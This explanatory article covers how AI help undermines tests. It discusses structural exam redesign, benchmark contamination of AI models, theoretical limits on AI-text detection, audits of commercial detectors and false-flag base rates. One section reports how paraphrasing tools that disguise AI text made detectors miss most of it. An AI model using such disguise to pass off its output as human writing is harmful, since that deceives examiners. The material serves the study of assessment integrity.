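# Designing tasks where AI assistance is irrelevant instead of detecting it

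## What does it mean to make AI help irrelevant to a test?

Universities, employers and researchers use tests to draw conclusions about people, such as that a graduate understands chemistry or that an applicant can program. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, anyone with an internet connection can have an AI system do much of the work these tests ask for. AI help, meaning any part of a submitted answer that an AI system produced, with or without permission, can make those conclusions wrong. People who rely on the results can leave the task as it is and judge afterwards, from the work or from monitoring, whether someone used AI. Or they can change the task so that its result still supports those conclusions even if nobody obeys a rule about AI. Developers of AI models face a similar problem when they test their models, because the questions and answers may have been in the training data.

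### What a grade is evidence of

*From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) uses a deliberately easy take-home essay as an example, in which students describe Bandura's social learning theory (a psychologist's account of how people learn by watching others) in 500 words. Twenty years ago, an examiner could infer from a clear summary that the student had read about the theory and understood it, with some risk that the text was copied or written by a paid ghostwriter. Now a chatbot can write the same summary in seconds, so a student who has never heard of Bandura can get the same good mark as one who knows the theory. The examiner can therefore conclude much less from the essay, even if it is as good as ever.

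Test designers call the ability or knowledge they want to measure the construct, which here is an understanding of the theory. Validity is the degree to which a score supports a particular conclusion about the construct, so a test can be valid only for a particular use. The mark on the Bandura essay may be decent evidence that a student can produce an acceptable text with whatever tools are available, but very poor evidence of what the same student could write alone.

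Keeping AI out does not guarantee validity either. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Corbin et al. (2025) on “Talk is cheap”*, points out that a handwritten exam under time pressure also measures who writes quickly and legibly and who stays calm. If the exam is meant to measure understanding of Bandura, neither handwriting speed nor a chatbot's help should affect the score.

In *Validity matters more than cheating*, Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) ask why cheating is bad. One common answer is that it gives the cheat an unfair advantage, but that treats education as a race. Where every student has to meet a fixed standard, one student's unearned grade does not lower anyone else's, though it may devalue the degree. Another answer is that cheats miss out on learning, but students with jobs and hobbies do too, and nobody punishes them for it. The answer that holds up best is that cheating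 misleads people about what a student can do. An exam that shuts out a capable student with a disability also misleads people, so cheating is one threat to validity among several, and nobody has shown that it is the largest.

On this view, using AI becomes unacceptable when it threatens a test's validity, and the test is at fault. A high-stakes assessment is of little use if it depends on students not using AI but cannot stop them. Dawson and colleagues go further and argue that institutions should not make rules that students will probably break. A widely broken rule is worse than no rule, because examiners still interpret the marks as if everyone had followed it. Detection software can create the same problem, since flagging a few essays may leave the examiner falsely confident about the others.

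Dawson and colleagues make this argument for systems with fixed standards, and they concede that validity is hard to handle where a test only ranks people, as in hiring tests and tournaments. When ten applicants compete for one job, an applicant who secretly uses AI does take something from another applicant, so the old complaint about unfairness applies again.

### Changing the rules or changing the task

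Most universities first responded to AI with instructions. In *Talk is cheap*, Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025) call such responses discursive changes, meaning changes that rely solely on instructions students "remain free to ignore". Structural changes alter the format or mechanics of the task itself, so their success does not depend on anyone understanding or obeying instructions.

The three researchers illustrated the difference between a rule and a structural change with two examples in an article for general readers that Stuff (2025) republished. A teacher can set a rule that students may use AI only to edit a take-home essay, or can change the structure by replacing the essay with a series of in-class writing tasks and watching the work develop. Similarly, a teacher can tell students not to use AI when they write computer code, or can hold a live, assessed conversation with each student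 about the choices in the code, where it hardly matters what the student was told about AI.

By this standard, much official policy is rule-only. The University of Leeds sorts assessments by traffic light, with red for no AI, amber for limited use and green for free use, and the University of Melbourne requires students to declare what they used. Carrigan, in *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, cites Corbin and colleagues' argument that such schemes assume students understand the rule, students choose to follow it, and somebody can check. All three assumptions are shaky. The line between having a question explained and getting a hint towards the answer is blurry even for a student who wants to respect it. Corbin also doubts that students even read the rules, telling Times Higher Education in *Universities’ AI safeguards promote ‘enforcement illusion’*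 (2025) that "no one reads boring admin." He and his co-authors compare the schemes to traffic lights on a road without cameras or patrols, and call the resulting false sense of security an enforcement illusion.

They also cite a figure, repeated by the education writer Potkalitsky, that up to 74% of students at one major institution did not complete their AI declarations appropriately. This makes the forms poor evidence of who used what, but it doesn't show how many students cheated, since a student can do honest work and forget the form.

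The case against rules relies heavily on the premise that no reliable detector exists. With one, traffic-light rules on AI use would start to work. Much of the argument therefore depends on how reliably software or people can recognise AI-written work, which is an empirical question. But even with a perfect detector, knowing that a student used AI would not settle whether the grade means what it should, because technically similar uses of AI can be legitimate in one activity and forbidden in another, according to *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026).

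Carrigan, who has run a large postgraduate programme, finds the thesis useful but overstated. Most students want to learn and to follow the rules, so clear rules help them. Clear rules also let norms form and make misconduct procedures more precise. The structural alternatives, moreover, are very hard to run for large classes. Both objections seem right, but the one about rules concerns guiding the willing majority while they learn. A certificate also has to be informative about the unwilling minority, because an employer cannot tell which graduates belong to it.

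A colour code can also specify exam conditions that enforce its rule on AI use. In a comment on Potkalitsky's essay, a reader from Queen Mary University of London explains that the university uses "red", a label also found elsewhere, to mean an invigilated or oral exam.

### Testing a person and testing a product

All of this assumes that somebody wants to know about the author, which is often not the case. In Crooked Timber's *The text is not the product* (2026), an academic distinguishes texts that are products in themselves from texts that are means to something else, and suggests that user manuals and the small print in contracts may be products. A student essay is a means, since nobody needs another 500 words on Bandura and the examiner will probably throw them away once the mark is recorded.

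The buyer of a product can check its quality and ignore who made it. A manual is good if people who follow it get the machine to run, and a mathematical proof is good if every step holds. AI help is already irrelevant in these cases, so they need neither a redesign nor a detector. Ansari considers extending the same logic to peer review, where scholars assess each other's papers before publication. Editors would judge a review by its quality and not by how much of it a human typed. Ansari finds this extension plausible but under-examined.

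Judging a product without regard to who made it works only if checking the product is practical. People often look at the author because inspecting the product would take too long, and a flaw in a contract may stay hidden until the parties end up in court. In such cases, a reader who ignores authorship loses an easy clue to quality and has to do more work to get a better one.

Many tests are hard to classify as tests of a person or of a product. An employer who sets a programming exercise usually discards the program, because the exercise is meant to predict the applicant's work over the following years. If employees there write all their code with AI, the exercise may need to measure what the applicant can do with AI, in which case a supervised test without it would measure the wrong thing, however secure it was. Ansari therefore proposes nine questions for designing an assessment, starting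 with what it should establish and reaching the role of AI only at the seventh.

### How good the AI is matters: an illustration

How much AI help damages a test of a person depends on the AI-alone score, which is the score an available AI system gets on the task with no human contribution. As a hypothetical example, suppose that unaided scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Everyone can tell whether their own work or the AI's is better, and may hand in the better one.

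A person's score then reflects their own ability only if their own work beats the AI's. If the AI alone scores *a*, everyone else gets exactly *a*. The share of people who beat the AI is 1 − Φ((*a* − 50)/10), where Φ(*z*) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above the mean.

| AI-alone score | Share whose score reflects their own ability | Mean score handed in | Standard deviation of scores handed in |
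|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 84% | 50.8 | 8.7 |
| 50 | 50% | 54.0 | 5.8 |
| 65 | 7% | 65.3 | 1.5 |

An AI that scores 40 does modest harm, because it raises the weakest 16% to the same mark and leaves the ranking above them unchanged. With an AI that scores 65, the test almost stops working, because 93% of people get the same mark and examiners can't tell someone who would have scored 30 from someone who would have scored 60. The average mark also rises sharply, which a dean who looked only at averages would mistake for better teaching.

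The ranking is even less accurate if a rule forbids the AI and only some people obey. An honest student who scores 60 then ranks below a dishonest one who would have scored 30 alone but submits the AI's work and scores 65. The sketch leaves out people who combine their own work with the AI's, which could make scores above the floor harder to interpret too. It also treats the AI's score as fixed, but each new model may raise it, so an unchanged test can move from the top row of the table to the bottom one.

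### Four ways to make the help irrelevant

The most obvious remedy is to exclude AI physically. In a supervised exam or an observed practical, everyone hands in their own work, so the AI-alone score drops out of the calculation. The exclusion need not cover the whole task. In one of Ansari's versions of the Bandura assignment, students write at home with any tools they like and then defend specific choices aloud, which AI cannot do for them. Exclusion is a matter of degree, though. In a large hall, a phone ban that no invigilator enforces is a rule-only approach. Glessmer also mentions smart glasses, and Dawson and colleagues cite evidence of more third-party cheating in exams than in assignments.

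A designer can also look for tasks on which AI adds nothing, which means pushing the AI-alone score below what almost any test-taker can achieve. Another version of the Bandura task asks students to compare the theory with a rival, using two specified studies, and to judge which better explains a case that the teacher supplies. A model can still draft a plausible answer, even though it hasn't seen the case in training. Ansari calls such measures friction, meaning that they make an AI-written answer harder to produce or worse, and that this effect fades as models improve. Gonsalves, whom Ansari cites, argues that tasks rooted in practical and personal context are more resilient. That view is based on what models could do in 2023, and Ansari seems right to treat the resistance as temporary. Anyone who relies on such tasks has to measure the AI-alone score and repeat the measurement when the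 next model comes out.

A test can also let everyone use AI and score them on how much they improve on what the AI produces alone. In Ansari's example, students get an AI-written account of Bandura's theory and must find its errors, check its claims against sources and justify their corrections. This measures skill in working with AI rather than unaided knowledge, which may not be what the examiner wanted. It also works only if students can do better than the AI. AI can criticise texts too, and if its critique is as good as the best student's, everyone can submit equally good work and the scores won't distinguish between them. Students also need equal access to AI, or the test partly measures who paid for a better model.

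Finally, a test can ask about events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can look up or leak the answers. A forecasting tournament asks for the probability that an event will happen by a given date, and the organisers score the forecasts once the date has passed. An AI may still forecast well, perhaps better than the person who submits its number, so the method does not isolate human skill. Over enough questions, a good record reflects real accuracy, whether the forecasts came from a person, an AI or both. The method is therefore sufficient for getting good forecasts but less useful for choosing a forecaster to hire.

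### When the test-taker is an AI model

Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. One of its examples is GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Models did markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because they had already been exposed to the originals. Testers call this contamination, meaning exposure to test questions or answers, in training or during the test, that raises a model's score without improving the ability being tested.

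A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions is like a candidate who got hold of the exam paper the night before. Cizek and Wollack, test security specialists quoted by Dawson and colleagues, list prior access to secure test materials alongside copying and collusion. But Bean and colleagues consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith, since published questions can end up in the huge collections of text used for training. A similar problem develops more slowly when researchers keep adjusting their methods to do better on a popular benchmark, until the methods suit that benchmark in particular, much as a school can teach to the test. Dawson and colleagues' advice to worry about validity rather than moralise therefore fits models even better than it fits students.

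| | Person takes the test | AI model takes the test |
|---|---|---|
| Help that spoils the score | Work that an AI system produced | Prior sight of the questions or answers |
| Detection | Detectors, monitoring | Checks for contamination |
| Rule-only approach | Traffic lights, declarations | Requests to keep the test out of training data |
| Structural change | Supervised or oral exams | Private or newly written questions |

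A canary string is an example of the rule-only row for models. Benchmark makers put this unique piece of text in their files so that developers can recognise the files and filter them out of the training data. It protects the benchmark only if developers do so. Bean and colleagues recommend canary strings, but also a held-out test, a set of questions that the makers keep private. A held-out test works without the developers' cooperation. A live benchmark relies on timing, as a forecasting tournament does, because its makers regularly refill it with questions written after the tested models were trained.

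The parallel fails because an invigilator can make a student leave a chatbot outside the exam room, whereas a contaminated model stores the answers in the same numerical parameters as everything else it has learned. Cutting the model's internet connection stops it from looking up answers but doesn't remove those it has already memorized. The tester therefore has to start earlier, by controlling who can see the questions and when.

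## How reliably can AI-written work be detected?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, the best commercial detectors caught nearly all text that came straight out of a chatbot and very rarely flagged human writing. Corbin and colleagues' case against rules rests on the premise that no reliable detector exists, which is out of date for this kind of text. Detectors do much worse when someone has disguised the text, though, and even a correct flag is poor evidence of how much of the work a student did.

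### How text detectors work

A text detector scores how closely a passage resembles AI output and flags the passage if the score exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of human work it flags. The false negative rate is the share of AI work it misses, and the hit rate is the share it catches. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, so a vendor's claim of "99% accuracy" means little unless the vendor gives both error rates.

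Early detectors relied on how predictable the wording was. A language model, the system behind a chatbot, assigns a probability to every possible next word, and perplexity measures how improbable a passage is according to those probabilities. Chatbots mostly pick likely words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. Developers also measure burstiness, the variation in sentence length and structure, which tends to be higher in human writing. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a cleverer method, DetectGPT, which makes many slightly altered versions of a passage and compares their probabilities with the original's. If a model wrote the passage, most alterations make it less probable, because the original wording already had a high probability. Alterations to human text have a less consistent effect.

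People can also write predictably, especially scholars with a strict style and people writing in a second language, so detectors can mistake their work for AI writing. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) reports in *AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗* (2026) that some universities stopped or restricted their use of detectors because of such errors.

Most newer detectors are trained classifiers. Their developers collect and label human and AI texts, then adjust a neural network until its output matches the labels. Pangram, a company whose detector appears in most of the recent studies, also has AI systems write "mirror" texts that resemble the human ones, which makes it harder for the network to rely on differences in topic. It then repeatedly retrains the network on the kinds of text the network misclassifies.

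A classifier can still learn to recognise a particular collection of texts instead of AI writing in general. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained classifiers on 30 measurable features of language, such as the variety of the vocabulary. On one standard collection, the classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.97 out of 1. (F1 combines the share of AI-written texts that are caught with the share of flags that are correct.) They did much worse on other collections and on text from other AI models, and the features that mattered most differed between collections, because the classifiers had partly learned to recognise the collection itself. Pudasaini and colleagues describe this as a failure of validity: a detector is itself a test, and a high score on one benchmark doesn't prove that it measures machine authorship. Their classifiers were much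 simpler than commercial products, so the finding doesn't show that those products fail, but it is a reason to test them on unfamiliar text.

Developers of AI models can also deliberately mark the text their models produce. In one watermarking method that Chakraborty and colleagues summarise, a rule based on the preceding words sorts the possible next words into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the model favours the green ones. Readers usually don't notice, but anyone who knows the rule can count the green words and find more than chance would produce. Rewording the text weakens the watermark. Watermarking also works only for models whose developers use it. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, gave the example of Google's SynthID, which couldn't identify content from ChatGPT because it is made by another company.

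### The best that any detector could do

No detector can separate two kinds of text that are the same. Sadasivan and colleagues turned this observation into a precise limit on detection in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023).

Let *H* be the probability distribution of the texts that people write for some assignment, and *M* the distribution of the texts that an AI system writes for it. Take any set of texts *E*, such as all those containing a semicolon. A human text falls into the set with probability *H*(*E*) and an AI text with probability *M*(*E*). The total variation distance between the two sources is the largest gap that any choice of set can produce:

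TV(*H*, *M*) = max over all *E* of |*M*(*E*) − *H*(*E*)|

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

With a fixed threshold, a detector flags some set of texts, *D*. Its hit rate is *M*(*D*) and its false positive rate is *H*(*D*). Since *D* is one of the sets in the definition, the gap between those two rates can't be larger than the largest gap. Therefore:

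hit rate ≤ false positive rate + TV(*H*, *M*)

A detector can catch 90% of AI texts while flagging 1% of human ones only if the total variation distance between the distributions of AI and human text is at least 0.89. If the distance is 0.2, a detector with the same false positive rate can catch at most 21% of AI texts.

Sadasivan and colleagues derive a similar limit for the AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Adding up the highest possible hit rate over all false positive rates shows that the AUC can be at most ½ + TV − TV²/2. If the TV distance is 0.2, for example, the AUC can be at most 0.68.

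They also argued that detection would get harder because more advanced models imitate human writing more closely, which reduces the distance between AI and human text. As evidence, they compared four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, and found that the estimated distance from human web text fell as the model grew. Because the true distance is extremely hard to estimate, they first replaced every word or word fragment with one of five group labels. This grouping can only hide differences between two sources, so the real distances may have been much larger. Developers also train today's chatbots to give helpful answers in a fairly consistent style, rather than to reproduce the whole range of human writing.

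The inequality also gives a lower bound on the distance. If a detector catches 98% of a collection of AI texts and flags almost no human ones, the distance between those two sources must be about 0.98 or more. The measurements below show that undisguised AI text is still about that far from human writing, so the limit hardly restricts detectors on that kind of text.

More text helps even when the distance is small. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time is hard to tell from a fair coin after one toss but easy after a thousand. Chakraborty and colleagues proved the equivalent for texts. If the distance for a single text is *δ*, the number of texts needed for reliable detection grows in proportion to 1/*δ*², so a distance of 0.1 requires on the order of a hundred texts. Longer texts also help, for much the same reason.

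The theorem is useful for finding out whether a bot runs a social media account with thousands of posts, but an examiner often has only one essay. A student's essays from a whole degree would be better evidence, but the theorem assumes that all the texts come independently from the same source, which isn't true if the student used AI for two essays out of ten.

### When every student writes differently

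Both results treat human writing as a single known distribution. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, objects that an examiner has one student's essay and usually doesn't know how that student writes. Some students may write much more like a chatbot than others, and the detector has to work for all of them.

Let *π* be the share of students whose own distribution lies within a distance *δ* of the AI's, and let *β* be the detector's hit rate. The basic limit applies to each of these students separately. The hit rate can exceed the student's own false positive rate by at most *δ*, so that rate is at least *β* − *δ*. Even if the detector never flags honest work by anyone else, the average over all students must satisfy:

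average false positive rate ≥ *π* × (*β* − *δ*)

In Garland's example, 10% of students write within a distance of 0.05 of the AI, and the detector catches 80% of AI-written essays. The average false positive rate is then at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5%. If 10,000 students each hand in an honest essay, the detector flags at least 750 of them on average. This bound holds for any method that looks only at a single text, so a better detector wouldn't help.

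A university might instead promise that no individual student faces a false positive rate above 1%. If the student whose writing is closest to the AI's is at a distance of 0.05 from it, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

The mathematics is correct, but the alarming numbers depend on inputs that nobody has measured. Garland acknowledges this and explains that the example is meant to reproduce the false positive rates of 10% to 20% in earlier studies. A distance of 0.05 is a strong assumption, because it means that even a detector built with complete knowledge of that student's habits could not have a hit rate more than five percentage points above its false positive rate.

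Garland gives two reasons to think such small distances are plausible. The first is that detectors in 2023 misclassified many essays by non-native speakers, but that may only show that those detectors were bad. The second is that human text and passages by older models were estimated to be 0.2 to 0.4 apart, which Garland treats as an upper limit for students in the overlapping group. However, this estimate pools many people's styles, and pooling can only reduce the distance to the AI, so individual students are on average at least as far away as the pool. A few may be much closer, but the pooled figure doesn't show that they are.

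This inequality also limits how many writers can be close to the AI. If a detector has a hit rate *β* and an average false positive rate *α*, then at most *α*/(*β* − *δ*) of the writers can be within a distance *δ* of the AI. For example, if a detector catches 90% of AI essays and flags 0.5% of human ones, at most about 0.6% of writers can be within 0.05 of the AI. Testing a detector on a group of students can therefore show how serious Garland's problem is for that group.

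The overlap also depends on the assignment. Garland notes that a 500-word summary of an assigned article leaves students little room to differ from each other or from an AI, while a reflection on personal experience leaves more. The Bandura essay in the previous section is therefore among the harder kinds of text to judge.

### Tests on text of known origin

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, when no chatbot could have written them. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blogs, résumés and reviews of products or restaurants. Four AI models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a passage of similar content and length to match each human one. The study then tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one on both the human and AI texts.

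In mid-2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested newer versions of the same three commercial products. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Three more recent models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) wrote 297 passages from a basic prompt and 297 imitating a particular author's style.

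| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas: human text flagged | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Jabarian and Imas: AI text missed, by model | 1.3–2.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 2.7–37% |
| Epoch AI: human text flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Epoch AI: plain AI text missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Epoch AI: style-imitating text missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |

The rows for Jabarian and Imas use a threshold of 0.5 on each detector's scale, while Epoch AI used each product's default verdict. At the 0.5 threshold, the open-source detector flagged 95% of human passages as AI-written, which makes it too unreliable to use. Its developers trained it on text from GPT-2, so its results are a poor guide to how current products perform.

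Accuracy varies even among commercial detectors. Originality.ai flagged only 0.1% of human text in the first test, but 16 of 165 fiction passages (10%) in the second. When Jabarian and Imas set a stricter limit, allowing detectors to flag at most 0.5% of human text, only Pangram still caught nearly all the AI text. All the products had more difficulty with very short passages, and Originality.ai rejected some of those under 50 words.

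A detector that made no errors on 495 passages could still have a false positive rate near 0.6%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing no errors in 495 independent passages. The passages weren't fully independent, because each author contributed five. If errors depend mostly on a writer's style, the sample is closer to 99 writers, and the same calculation allows for a detector that misjudges about 3% of writers.

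Neither test included student essays. Epoch AI chose well-known authors, who probably write more distinctively than a first-year student summarising a textbook, and old published texts may have been in the detectors' training data. Pangram reports a much lower false positive rate of 0.0041% on English text for its latest version, Pangram 4, but *Science and Technology Daily* points out that this figure comes from the company's own test data.

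### Real applicants and second-language writers

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied a group closer to the people examiners worry about, applicants to a competitive American master's programme in public policy. It covered 7,462 applications, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. Three of the six admissions cycles came before applicants could make much use of ChatGPT, so nearly any essay flagged in those cycles would be a false positive. GPTZero, set to report only essays it judged AI-written with high confidence, flagged almost none of them.

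These were real applicants, many of them from abroad, and an applicant counted as flagged if even one of their five essays was flagged. The result is hard to reconcile with Garland's example. If 10% of those applicants had written within 0.05 of the AI, a detector with a hit rate of only 50% would have flagged at least 4.5% of the early essays. But applicants to a selective programme may write better than the average student, and a personal statement leaves more room for individuality than a summary of Bandura.

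After ChatGPT appeared, the share of applicants with at least one flagged essay rose steeply, reaching 56% in the 2025 cycle. All of them had signed a statement that they hadn't used generative AI. This is strong evidence against relying on a rule alone. The true figure is probably higher, since the detector was set to avoid false positives and the count left out essays that were only partly AI-written.

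The worry about second-language writers dates from 2023, when seven detectors misclassified 61% of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Commentators still cite this figure as if it described current tools, as *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) does. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. Their study covered only one programme, so it can't rule out bias in other detectors or against other kinds of students, but the 2023 figure should no longer be used to estimate how newer detectors perform.

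In 2025, 69% of international applicants had essays flagged, compared with 39% of domestic applicants, probably because more of them used AI. *Science and Technology Daily* notes that non-native speakers who use AI to translate or polish their own text may be flagged for it. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the institution meant to forbid such help, and making the detector more accurate wouldn't resolve that.

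Human readers were much worse than software. Admissions staff rated how likely each essay was to be AI-written, and their ratings achieved an AUC of 0.70 against GPTZero's verdicts. Of the essays they considered more likely AI than human, GPTZero classified about a third as something other than AI-written. The staff still gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after Isley and colleagues adjusted for the essays' quality and whether GPTZero had classified them as AI-written. If an institution refuses to use detection software, its readers may therefore still judge essays by their own private guesses about AI use.

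### Disguised text

The results so far mostly concern text pasted straight from a chatbot. People who want to avoid detection can make the text harder to detect, and companies sell software that does this. In Epoch AI's test, all three detectors missed a substantial share of the AI-written text that imitated a particular author, including 24% to 29% of the scientific writing.

A detector that withstands one product for disguising AI text can fail almost completely against another. Jabarian and Imas tested one such product and found that Pangram still caught nearly all longer passages, while GPTZero missed around half or more of the altered text in most categories. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used a different product on academic abstracts, and both detectors missed more than 96% of the AI text. They didn't check whether the altered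 abstracts kept their meaning, so some might have been useless to a student.

Developers of detectors and of AI writing tools will keep updating their software, so a detection rate measured this year may not hold next year. Jabarian and Imas expect an arms race and recommend regular public audits of detectors, similar to stress tests for banks.

Detectors tend to miss the cases that matter most to people who rely on grades. They are most likely to catch students who used AI carelessly or didn't realise they were breaking a rule, and least likely to catch those who planned to deceive.

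### How many flags are wrong?

Even when a detector has a low false positive rate, a large share of the accusations based on it can be false. That share depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of submissions that contain the AI help in question. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 90% of AI-written essays and flags 1% of human ones. If 100 of the essays are AI-written, the detector would flag about 90 of them and 99 human ones, so just over half of the flagged essays would be human-written.

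Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, and a detector flags 90% of the AI-written essays and 1% of the human-written ones. It flags 900 AI-written essays and 90 human-written ones, so 90 of its 990 flags, or about 9%, are wrong.

Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If 100 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so 52% of its flags are wrong. With the same detector, that percentage would be lower if more of the essays were AI-written.

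| Share of essays that are AI-written | Wrong flags, at a 1% false positive rate | Wrong flags, at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 52% | 10% |

The right-hand column shows why the improvement in detectors matters. According to Pudasaini and colleagues, Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, states a false positive rate below 1% for whole documents. That could mean a rate just below 1% or a rate of 0.1%, and the consequences are very different in a class where few students cheat.

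The table also suggests that a flag is more trustworthy where AI use is common, as it was among the admissions essays. Innocent people are still flagged, though, with 50 in the top row of the middle column and 99 in the bottom row.

The risk of a false flag also grows with the number of essays a student submits. With a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, someone who writes 40 honest essays during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. At 0.1% the chance is 4%. In practice the errors probably aren't independent, because something about a person's style may trigger them. Fewer students are then falsely flagged, but the same ones are flagged repeatedly. Aformeziem describes a British complaint by a student with autism whom a university accused and later cleared. The same software had flagged an earlier piece of the student's work, which the university had also found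 to be human-written. An examiner who treats a second flag as independent confirmation of the first can therefore be badly wrong.

### What a flag cannot show

Even with a good detector, an institution has to decide a lot for itself, as a recent case shows. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes how the organisers of a large AI research conference screened position papers, which argue for a view. The track's chairs allowed authors to use AI in writing these papers only for copy-editing and similar peripheral changes. The detector Pangram gave 28% of the 969 submissions a score of 100%.

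A paper can get that score even if AI didn't write every word. Pangram divides a document into windows, by default of about 250 to 350 words, and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. The score is the share of the document covered by windows with a probability above 0.75, so one heavily AI-written paragraph can get a whole window flagged. When the chairs reanalyzed the same submissions with windows of about 100 words, the share scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Smaller windows also made the detector less sensitive. Of ten papers that ChatGPT had written entirely, only seven still scored 90% or more.

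The chairs probably checked for false positives more carefully than most universities do. They ran the default version on 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, and none reached 50%. They also had an AI model edit or write ten passages in a dozen ways. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses, but no passages that AI had only proofread or lightly copy-edited, or in which it had completed 20% or less of the text. Ten passages are a small sample to base such decisions on.

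The chairs rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, normally without appeal. They listed 77 of these solely for a score of at least 90%. The other 101 met lower thresholds combined with further evidence, such as a score of at least 50% on a submission whose authors had denied using AI or declared nothing. Another 123 authors or teams had to show that they had followed the policy or face rejection.

AI editing can easily cause text to be flagged. Karr and colleagues had a model rewrite 642 published abstracts to improve the prose. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten versions and GPTZero 38%. For rewritten abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. The flags for AI wording were correct, since a model had rewritten the text, and whether such rewriting is acceptable depends on the rules. Karr and colleagues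 therefore overstate their case when they conclude that detectors penalize acceptable editing. They also asked the model for more than a grammar check, which may explain why the ten lightly edited passages at NeurIPS fared much better.

Karr and colleagues are right that the score can't show whether AI polished a person's original argument or supplied the argument itself. For Nature's *AI-detection tools have made huge leaps forward* (2026), journalists checked an article by Elena Vicario, director of research integrity at the publisher Frontiers. According to *Science and Technology Daily*, Vicario had supplied all the ideas and written the draft, used AI to polish the language, and then had the text edited by hand. An older version of Pangram scored it 100% AI, and Pangram 4 scored it 96%. A chatbot's essay on a topic its supposed author had never studied could get the same score.

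A detector examines wording, so examiners, who usually want to know about understanding, need other evidence. The American Association for Cancer Research, which screens peer reviews with Pangram, asked one reviewer about a suspicious result, and the reviewer admitted using AI. In the 123 doubtful cases, NeurIPS asked for a version history that included the paper before and after AI edited it, with an analysis showing that AI had added no new substance. Pangram itself advises universities to look at drafts, notes and revision histories alongside its scores.

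## What happens when universities change the exam instead?

Examiners can get more direct evidence of what a student understands by watching the student work or asking questions, and more universities are now doing so. These changes take staff time and can make a test narrower, or harder for some students, so whether they are worthwhile depends partly on how much cheating they would prevent.

### How many students cheat with AI?

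The largest survey of undergraduates' AI use, published in Science in May 2026, covered more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities in the United States. Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley conducted it with colleagues at Cornell and the University of Technology Sydney. Students who cheat have reason to lie about it, so the researchers used list randomisation, which estimates how common a behaviour is without asking anyone to admit to it.

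In a made-up example, half the students, chosen at random, see a list of four harmless activities and say only how many of them they have done. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, using AI where the course forbids it. If the first group's average is 1.80 and the second group's is 1.89, the extra item accounts for the difference of 0.09, so about 9% of students have cheated in this way. An answer of "two" could refer to any two items, so it gives nothing away about the person. (An answer of "five" does, which is why designers choose activities that few people would all have done.)

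The method needs a lot of people because it subtracts one noisy average from another. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 1, 60,000 respondents give a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. For a class of 86, the margin would be about 42 points, which is too wide to be useful.

Chirikov told Kapoor in an interview for the University of California that about two-thirds of the students used generative AI, and that at least 9% of those had used it to cheat. That is about 6% of all students. Among daily users, 26% had cheated this way, compared with 7% of monthly users. Students who are inclined to cheat may use AI more, so this doesn't show that frequent use leads to cheating.

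The true figure today is probably higher. The data are from spring 2024, and Chirikov says the survey already feels as if it came "from a past life". Students also had to realise that what they did was forbidden in order to report it, and the rules are often unclear. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) reports that 94% of students in a 2026 British survey use generative AI in assessed work, but that includes permitted uses, so it isn't an estimate of cheating.

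Grades provide evidence that doesn't depend on what students admit. In another study, Chirikov analysed more than 500,000 grades from a large research university in Texas. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* reports that the share of A grades in courses with a lot of writing and programming rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT appeared. The rise was 16 points larger in courses that relied heavily on homework than in those that relied more on supervised exams.

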